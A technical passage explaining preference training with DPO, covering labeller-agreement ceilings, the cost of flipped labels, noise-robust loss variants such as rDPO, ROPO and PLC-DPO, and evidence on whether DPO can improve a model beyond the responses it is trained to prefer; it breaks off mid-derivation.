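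Measured agreement doesn't determine the ceiling exactly, but it does give a range. If $d$ is the distance of $p$ from one half, then $C = \tfrac12 + \mathbb{E}[d]$ and $A = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$. Since $d$ is at most one half, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares,

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{A - 1/2}{2}}$$

The ceiling equals the measured agreement when labellers are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. It reaches the upper limit when labellers split in the same proportion on every pair. The table applies the formula to the agreement figures above, treating labellers as independent draws from one pool and ignoring sampling error.

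| Labellers and task | Measured agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors comparing model outputs | 73% | 73–84% |
| Volunteers comparing similar summaries | 65% | 65–77% |
| Volunteers comparing unequal summaries | 87% | 87–93% |
| Researchers comparing proposals, before discussion | 53% | 53–62% |

The ceiling applies only to labels the model was not trained on. A large network can match nearly every label in its training data by memorising individual votes. In the 90/10 and 60/40 example, a quarter of the recorded labels go against the majority. A model with 100% training accuracy has learned those labels too, so in those pairs it favours the response that most new labellers would not choose.

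Wills and colleagues also show that a model can fall below the ceiling by at most $\sqrt{2\,\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is its excess loss, meaning its loss on the whole population of comparisons minus the lowest loss any predictor could reach. An excess loss of 0.005 guarantees agreement within 10 percentage points of the ceiling. The actual shortfall can be much smaller. When 70% of people preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, the best scores had an excess loss of 0.008, which would allow a shortfall of almost 13 points, but they ranked every pair correctly and so had no shortfall.

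These limits on predicting labels do not cap the quality of what the model writes. Suppose every pair splits 60/40, so that no predictor can match more than 60% of fresh labels. At a beta of 0.1, fitting that preference exactly multiplies the odds of the majority's favourite over the other response by about 58. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the trained model would choose the favourite over the other about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for the labellers.

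A model's output can also be poor when the ceiling is high. If every pair compares a mediocre answer with gibberish, labellers will agree almost perfectly, and a model can learn their preferences perfectly without learning what a good answer looks like. Wills and colleagues caution that accuracy on preference pairs doesn't by itself show that a model's responses have improved.

### When judging is hard

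TASTE tests whether language models can predict experts' preferences on a task that experts find difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both scores. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

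Selecting confident judgements seems to have mattered more than discussion. Across all judgements, agreement with the researchers in the other discussion pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, though these figures are based on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. The two-point minimum raised agreement further. Filtering this way gives cleaner labels by removing the contested cases, so a model trained on the rest would get no guidance on them.

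Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the final labels 77% of the time. The figure was 83% for pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. A model that accurately predicted the majority view could match the labels more often than an individual researcher does, so neither figure is a ceiling for models.

The models they tested did much worse, scoring between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, improving from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even 60% is only narrowly above chance.

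Part of the shortfall looks like systematic bias. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched only about a quarter on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring guide told both models and researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so in their explanations. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

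A judge like this would be a poor source of preference labels. Random errors in 40% of labels would leave a fifth of the original signal, though a large enough dataset could compensate for the loss. But extra labels can't correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong proposal.

Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently.

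Low scores may not mean poor judgement. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule gave researchers about six minutes alone with each proposal and another four to discuss it. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research.

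## What do wrong labels cost, and can a changed loss repair them?

Randomly flipping labels weakens the preference between two responses but does not change which one is preferred. At a flip rate of $\eta$, the preference's distance from an even split is multiplied by $1-2\eta$. If 20% of labels are flipped, a 90/10 preference appears in the data as 74/26.

Weaker preferences take more labels to detect. Random error in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal weakened by a factor of $1-2\eta$ needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels.

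| Flip rate | A 90/10 preference appears as | Signal left | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82/18 | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 74/26 | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66/34 | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58/42 | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 54/46 | 10% | 100 times |
| 49% | 50.8/49.2 | 2% | 2,500 times |

The last column is for preferences close to an even split. Stronger preferences need a larger increase, because their labels would have been nearly unanimous without the errors.

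More data can't repair errors that favour one type of response. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first response, $\eta_0$ the chance that a labeller who should choose it chooses the second, and $\eta_1$ the chance of the opposite mistake. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give the share of labels for the first response as

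$$\tilde p = (1-\eta_0)\,p + \eta_1\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 60% of people, on reflection, prefer a plain, accurate answer to a polished, vague one. If labellers wrongly reject the plain answer 30% of the time and the polished one only 5% of the time, the plain answer gets $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4$, or 44% of the labels. The labels now favour the polished answer, although both error rates are well below 50%. Liang and colleagues treat equal and unequal flip rates as equivalent, because swapping the positions of two responses also swaps their rates. That works for errors tied to position, but not for errors tied to polish or length, which stay with the response wherever it appears.

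### Why one wrong label can outweigh several right ones

DPO gives most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's current implicit rewards. Suppose a model has learned from many pairs to favour accurate answers by a margin of 2. A similar new pair with the correct label gets a weight of 0.12 in the gradient. If its label is flipped, the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large. As Liang and colleagues point out, this amplifies the effect of errors. If everyone prefers the accurate answer and 20% of labels are flipped, the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel at a margin of $\log 4$, or 1.39, and learning a general rule can't raise the average margin on such pairs any further.

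A model can still fit individual pairs by memorising them, including pairs with wrong labels. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Reddit summaries with 20% of the labels flipped. The model won 56.8% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred summaries after one pass through the data, but only 48.6% after three.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model had ranked four candidate solutions to each problem, and the researchers flipped some of the resulting labels at random. DPO scored 58.7 with the original labels, and 56.2, 47.6 and 42.1 with 10%, 20% and 30% of them flipped. The paper calls these figures win rates, but they are probably accuracies, because it also gives 58.7 as DPO's accuracy on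 GSM8K. If so, flipping 20% of the labels turned a gain of 6.4 points over the score before preference training (52.3) into a loss of 4.7.

The damage from wrong labels varies a lot between models and tasks. Liang and colleagues flipped 20% and 40% of the labels in several datasets and had GPT-4 judge the results. The table gives DPO's win rates against an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summaries for Reddit.

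| Model and training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

With 20% of labels flipped, the drop ranges from about 4 points to more than 14. The first drop is less certain than the others because the first figure in the table comes from a published model rather than a new run. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) reports a drop of 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2 at the same flip rate, but doesn't make clear whether this means 8.7 points, which would take DPO's win rate from 62.8% to 54.1%, or 8.7% of the original rate, which would take it to 57.3%.

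Papers on noisy preferences often cite a much larger figure, a possible 30-point drop in win rate from 10 more points of noise. It comes from the abstract of a Google study by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, but in the body of the paper it applies only to very noisy data. The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a much smaller language model, grouped them into four pairs, and used the reward model to label the pairs with a controlled share of errors. They then used the same reward model to compare the outputs before and after DPO.

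When the label error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half its comparisons with the untrained one at a 45% error rate, and won fewer than half only at 50%, where labels are pure chance. This pattern is expected from the arithmetic, because going from 40% to 50% removes the last fifth of the signal and, with it, the model's remaining advantage.

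Gao and colleagues also compared errors that were equally likely in every pair with errors that occurred mostly in close pairs, and found no significant difference when the overall error rate was the same. None of their error types consistently favoured one kind of response, so the result doesn't extend to systematic bias.

Their design also explains part of the difference from the other experiments. Because one reward model both supplied the labels and did the judging, the labels had no errors until noise was added. Public datasets already contain errors. If 25% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips 20% at random, the combined error rate is 35%, since the remaining signal (one minus twice the error rate) is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The unaltered dataset has already lost half its signal, so using it as the baseline understates the value of perfectly clean labels.

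### A guarantee for noisy labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that under certain conditions a model can learn from labels with many random errors and still rank nearly all new pairs correctly. The proof covers DPO, IPO and related losses. It represents each prompt by the vector that the model computes just before its answer, and assumes that these vectors form two clusters, one for prompts where one answer is right and one for prompts where the other is. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions, $N$ the number of training examples, and $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly the clusters are packed. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and the flip rate satisfies

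$$\eta \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first condition says that more examples allow a higher flip rate. For loosely packed clusters, the number required grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\eta)^2\big)$, which contains the same factor as the table at the start of this section. The second expression depends strongly on the clusters. With 4,096 dimensions, as in some Llama models, the exponential is about 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.1$ but 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.05$, too large to be much of a guarantee.

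The proof's assumptions are very different from the conditions in an ordinary chat dataset. Each response is a single token, drawn from the same two options for every prompt. Label flips are independent, and training stops after a limited number of steps, before the loss has moved far from its starting value. The proof also concerns how the model ranks pairs of responses, and earlier experiments found that this ranking poorly predicts the quality of the text a model generates.

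Still, experiments on real models support the prediction about separation. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's collection of statements that express, or reject, a particular attitude. They raised the flip rate from 0% to 50% in steps of 5 points and averaged ten runs. When the model represented an attitude's two sets of statements very differently, accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate. Accuracy began to fall at a lower rate for a less clearly separated attitude, a desire to remove safety precautions. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and tolerated less. Developers can therefore measure separation before training, though they have to repeat the measurement for each model.

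### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

The simplest repairs assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Write $m$ for the margin, $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, and $\varepsilon$ for the flip rate that the developer assumes. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It applies label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, and treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

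$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the plus to a minus and divide by one minus twice the flip rate. They call the result robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The minus sign makes the errors cancel on average. Let $m$ be the margin in the true direction. A correct label gives the numerator above, and a flipped label gives the same expression with $m$ and $-m$ exchanged. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, we get

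$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(m)\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)$$

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves the loss that clean labels would have given.

The two methods correct in opposite directions. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, cDPO adds $\varepsilon m$ to the DPO loss, which penalises large margins, while rDPO subtracts $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$, which rewards them. If the true preference is 90/10 and label flips have turned it into 74/26, rDPO with $\varepsilon$ set to the correct 20% recovers 90/10. Plain DPO learns 74/26, and cDPO shrinks the preference further, to 64/36. But cDPO does protect against overconfidence when each pair has only one label. With $\varepsilon$ at 20%, its loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, whereas plain DPO's loss keeps falling as the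 margin grows.

rDPO needs the right flip rate, and an estimate that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. In the same example, assuming 10% gives a preference of 80/20. Assuming 30% gives $(0.74-0.3)/0.4$, or 110%, which no margin can fit, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. For a pair with a single label, this happens at any positive $\varepsilon$, because the bonus never runs out. Early stopping then matters even more than in plain DPO.

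Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the label error rate is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Log loss on held-out labels with the same errors can't identify the rate, because that loss is lowest with no correction. Developers would need some cleaner labels or a separate measure of label quality. They would also need to know how much of the apparent noise is disagreement between people. If 26% of people prefer the second response, rDPO with $\varepsilon$ set to 20% turns a correct 74/26 split into 90/10.

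Even with the right rate, correction doesn't recover the lost information. At an assumed rate of 40%, the division multiplies the difference between the losses from a right and a wrong label by five, and at 45% by ten. Chowdhury and colleagues note that training on the undivided loss leads to the same policy with bounded variance, but leaving out the division shrinks the signal along with the noise. For a simplified class of models, they prove that rDPO's shortfall in reward is at most proportional to

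$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping this bound constant takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, just as the arithmetic of flips suggests.

Liang and colleagues tested rDPO on six combinations of model and dataset. It did worse than plain DPO in all six without added flips, worse in three and better in three with 20% flips, and better in all six with 40%. The largest gain was on Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B, where it scored 46.0% to DPO's 35.2%. cDPO did badly in the same tests, scoring 58.9% to DPO's 82.7% with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback at 40% flips. Liang and colleagues show that flips leave cDPO's optimum unaffected only at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where it gives every pair a target margin of zero.

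Increasing beta, which strengthens DPO's pull towards the reference model, is no substitute for these corrections. When Gao and colleagues tried it, results under noise didn't generally improve and sometimes got worse.

### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

Other methods try to find the wrong labels. Their evidence is usually the model's own margin, since a pair that contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data is more likely to be mislabelled. Robust preference optimisation (ROPO), the method that Liang and colleagues introduce, applies this in the loss by adding a bounded term to the DPO loss:

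$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

In most of the experiments $\alpha$ is 14, so the second term dominates. Before scaling, that term can't exceed one per pair, however strongly the label contradicts the model. In the earlier example with a learned margin of 2, a flipped label gets a weight of 0.59 and a correct one 0.40, so the wrong label has only 1.5 times the weight of the correct one instead of seven times.

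Between rounds of training, ROPO also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In a test with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the pairs it selected were mislabelled, compared with about 34% when pairs were ranked by the DPO loss. If 20% of a dataset's labels were flipped, removing pairs at that 60% rate would take out 12 wrong labels and 8 right ones from every 100 pairs, halving the error rate among the rest to 10%. To keep the prompts from the removed pairs, ROPO samples new responses to them from the model and pairs each with one of the original responses, assuming the original is better.

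This method doesn't require an exact flip rate, but it removes a share of pairs fixed in advance, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge may be too high or too low. It also exaggerates the majority's preference when labellers disagree. With the bounded term alone, the model would choose the majority's favourite every time, whether the majority is 55% or 99%. At $\alpha = 14$, the full loss turns labels split 74/26 into a preference of about 97%. The researchers keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly to protect minority views, but at this setting it gives them little protection.

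With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO scored 87.7% to DPO's 82.7% for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, and 75.8% to 49.6% on Reddit summaries. But it also led by 16 points on Reddit without added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels are noisy, though the lead may also come from ROPO's training on fresh responses, which DPO does not use. Their tests of ROPO's separate parts on UltraFeedback are more informative. The new loss alone scored slightly less than DPO on unaltered labels, 89.2% to 90.6%, but more with 40% flipped, 86.3% to 82.7%. Adding filtering to the new loss raised its score on the flipped labels to 88.1%.

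Dr.DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO) gives pairs less weight the higher their loss, but removes none. It doesn't need a flip rate, only a setting for how strongly to reduce the weight. Qu and colleagues compared it with the two loss corrections and with their own method, PACMR-DPO, on Reddit summaries. They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass and had GPT-5.1 compare each model's outputs with plain DPO's on 800 prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

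| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +41 |
| Dr.DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 |

Results on Anthropic's dialogues were similar, with cDPO doing worse than plain DPO and the other methods doing better. Dr.DPO beat rDPO at moderate flip rates, but its lead over plain DPO shrank when 40% of labels were flipped. At that rate, disagreement between the model and a label is weaker evidence that the label is wrong, because the model was trained on so many wrong labels.

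PACMR-DPO shows this loss of discrimination. It trains a small network to set each pair's weight, and judges the weights by whether the model's preference stays the same after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. With 20% of the labels flipped on Reddit summaries, correctly labelled pairs received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped on the dialogues, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones.

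### Reversing labels instead of discarding them

A wrong label, once identified, can be reversed and is then as useful as a right one. Posterior label correction (PLC-DPO; Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore divides each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is flipped, or the two responses are roughly tied. It standardises the pair's margin by subtracting a running average over recent pairs and dividing by their spread. A high result shifts weight to the ordinary DPO loss, and a low result shifts it to the same loss with the label reversed. A result near zero shifts some of the weight to a loss that discourages any large margin. Corrections start after a warm-up period of plain DPO.

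The method doesn't require a flip rate, but because it subtracts the average margin, it treats any below-average margin as evidence of a flip. Suppose every label is correct, and margins average 1.0 with a spread of 0.5. A pair with a margin of 0.2 gets a standardised score of −1.6, so it counts towards a flip even though the model agrees with the label. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the method put 27% of its total weight on flips when the researchers had flipped 5% of labels, and 47% when they had flipped 30%. The weight rose with the added flip rate but was far above it both times. Natural errors in UltraFeedback probably explain some of the excess.

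PLC-DPO nevertheless won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO trained on the same data, averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method won 55.5%. In an experiment that flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO won between 62% and 71% of comparisons with DPO trained on unaltered labels, and ROPO won between 55% and 65%. That test has only 80 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. PLC-DPO did best with 20% of labels flipped, which is more likely to be chance than a benefit of wrong labels.

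Reversal seems to account for most of the gain. Removing it lowered the average on four test sets from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the treatment of ties lowered it only to 57.6%. The tie weight also barely rises with human disagreement. On a separate dataset with several judgements per pair, it averaged 0.08 where people were unanimous and 0.10 where most of them called the pair a tie.

The greatest risk is that training reinforces the model's own mistakes. When Cho and colleagues removed the warm-up and the confidence check, the average fell to 48.9%, slightly below plain DPO. With both in place and 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. They acknowledge that the margin is unreliable when the model and its reference share systematic errors. If the model has already learned to favour polish over accuracy, PLC-DPO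 treats a correct label for a plain but accurate answer as a flip and trains against it.

### Do fewer, better pairs beat more pairs?

For estimating the direction of a weak preference, $n$ labels with flip rate $\eta$ are about as informative as $n(1-2\eta)^2$ clean ones. A hundred thousand labels with 20% flips are therefore equivalent to 36,000 clean labels, and with 40% flips to only 4,000. Filtering helps if it removes enough errors. If ROPO's filter cut the 100,000 labels with 20% flips to 80,000 with 10% flips, they would be equivalent to about 51,000 clean labels. Discarding 20,000 at random would instead leave the equivalent of about 29,000.

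Filtering too much removes good pairs as well. Liang and colleagues compared removing 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs. The two larger shares gave the best results, and they recommend 20%. How well filtering works also depends on the kind of errors in the data. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only pairs with confident labels helped considerably against some types of noise. This kind of filtering can remove close calls, where honest mistakes are common, but random flips are as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones.

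Even correct labels can teach a model very little. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) scores each prompt by how much preferences vary across pairs of the model's responses. If all the responses are about equally good, every comparison is close to a coin toss, and the updates from different pairs largely cancel out. The paper proves that a prompt with low variance can produce only a small DPO gradient. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. Most of a dataset can therefore be unnecessary, although this result doesn't show that any tenth would work, or that the same tenth would suit another model.

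Selecting informative pairs can conflict with selecting reliable ones. Abas and colleagues picked rejected solutions whose probability under the reference model was close to the chosen solution's, because such pairs give a stronger training signal. In their data, human agreement was 72% for pairs near the bottom of the range of difficulty measures, where the gap was small and the judge was unsure, and 90% for pairs near the top. High-variance prompts partly avoid the conflict because their responses differ clearly in quality.

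Cheap labels from the model itself would remove the need to economise, but they have the same weakness as PLC-DPO's corrections, with no outside labels to constrain them. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) reports that training on pairs the model had labelled itself gave worse results than SFT. Training on its own labels can make a model's existing preferences more consistent, but if the model can't tell which of two answers is right, more of these labels will repeat the same mistake.

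## Can a model become better than the responses it was trained to prefer?

Training a model to imitate answers worse than its own usually makes it worse. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so in principle it could train a model to write better answers than either one. This matters most where good answers are expensive to collect, or where nobody can write a better answer than the model's own. Two studies from 2025 disagree about whether it happens. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue that the quality gap between the two responses can be enough to improve the model, even when both are worse than what it already writes.

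### The case for a ceiling

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after SFT but before preference training. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them by reward-model score. When building the preference pairs, they varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. Before DPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

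| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6% |

In the first four rows, the gap widens as the chosen responses improve, so we can't tell from these rows which of the two matters. The last row is more informative because its gap is smaller than the first row's, yet the model scored almost eight points higher.

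A second experiment separated the two factors more carefully. With the gap held roughly constant, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% when the gap was large, and from 21.3% to 28.4% when it was small. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8 points.

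This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more in this data than the gap between chosen and rejected responses. It does not establish that the chosen responses set a ceiling on the model's quality, because Pan and colleagues report only benchmark scores and do not compare the tuned model's answers with the chosen responses. Training on even the weakest of their datasets raised the model's scores well above their starting point.

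### When DPO turns into imitation

Pan and colleagues also prove that one form of DPO is nearly the same as SFT. In this form, the chosen responses stay fixed while the model in training keeps writing new rejected ones. Two things then happen. If beta is small, the implicit rewards stay close to zero, so the weight on every pair is close to one half. And the push against the rejected responses cancels out on average, because the model's probabilities always sum to one:

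$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Pushing down a random sample of the model's own answers, each with the same force, has no overall direction. What remains is the push towards the chosen responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

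With beta at 0.1, the KL penalty has a weight of only 0.05. The experiments agree with the theorem. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 35.8% after further SFT on the best responses and 37.6% after DPO with fresh rejected responses. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%.

Imitation has a limit, because the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the chosen responses in the proportions found in the data. But the theorem depends on where the rejected responses come from. If another model generated them and they stay fixed, the effect of training away from them no longer cancels, and it can improve the model. All the experiments by Geng and colleagues use rejected responses of this kind.

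### The case for the gap

In their simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold headings in an answer, which anyone can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, used 5.9 headings on average. The researchers trained copies of it on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
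| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it use fewer headings. When it was trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it used 81, although no answer in the data had more than three. The last two rows of the table rule out the possibility that DPO adds headings regardless of which answers are labelled as preferred.

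Geng and colleagues then tried the same idea on general ability. Their student was Tülu 3 8B after SFT, the same model Pan and colleagues used. They labelled the pairs by model size, as the Olmo 3 team later did. A small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected one. For comparison, they tested the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data came from much larger models, was judged by GPT-4o and cost about $10,000. The student averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before DPO.

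| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | Several models, most of them much stronger | 63.0 |

For the best pair, the averages obscure differences between benchmarks. Training raised the student's score on the MATH benchmark from 31.2 to 42.6, a large gain but still well below the 63.1 scored by the 3B Qwen model it learned from. The student also ended below the 3B model on general knowledge and the two coding tests. On the other seven benchmarks, it finished ahead of both its own starting score and the 3B model.

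The 1.5B pair is a cleaner test because the 1.5B model is weaker than the student on almost every task. It solves 66.2% of GSM8K problems, while the student solved 76.0% before training and 79.8% after. A model can therefore become better than the source of its chosen responses, at least on some tasks.

Control experiments make it unlikely that just any training would have had this effect. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response written by a model close to or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's raised its score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. These last two differences are small but in the expected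 directions.

### Where the gains stop

To find out how large the gap must be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's dataset fits the same curve, although it was built quite differently.

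*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that pairs with a large quality gap contribute little to the gradient once the model has learned to tell the two responses apart. This is likely one reason for the plateau.

The benefit of better chosen responses also levelled off, but at a different point, once the model that wrote them was about as good as the student. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. The comparison is a little unfair to SFT, since the student had already been through a round of SFT on strong data.

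Two of the 21 datasets made the student model worse. Both took their chosen responses from the 72B model, with rejected responses from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than anything the student writes, making them less likely suppresses good behaviour. Similarity between the chosen and rejected responses may also have contributed, as it did in Razin's experiments with near-identical refusals, because large models of one family probably answer many prompts similarly. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

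### One formula for both positions

Pan and colleagues derive a formula that can test both claims. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

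Among pairs that compare responses A and B, A wins in proportion to $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$, and B wins in proportion to $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. The odds of A winning are therefore A's ratio of chosen to rejected frequency divided by B's. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which each response's score is the log of its own chosen-to-rejected ratio. Substituting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives the result.

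Suppose responses are either good or bad. The reference model gives good ones 60% of the time, while 50% of the chosen set and 30% of the rejected set are good. The chosen set is worse than the model's own output, so SFT on it would pull the model down towards 50%. DPO uses the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency, which is 50/30 for good responses and 50/70 for bad ones, a relative gain of 2.33 for good responses. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a good response rise from 1.5 to 3.5, or a probability of 78%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is squared and the probability is 89%. At the usual $\beta = 0.1$, it is above 99.9%.

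So Pan's own formula doesn't impose a general ceiling. With $\beta = 1$, it can be rearranged as

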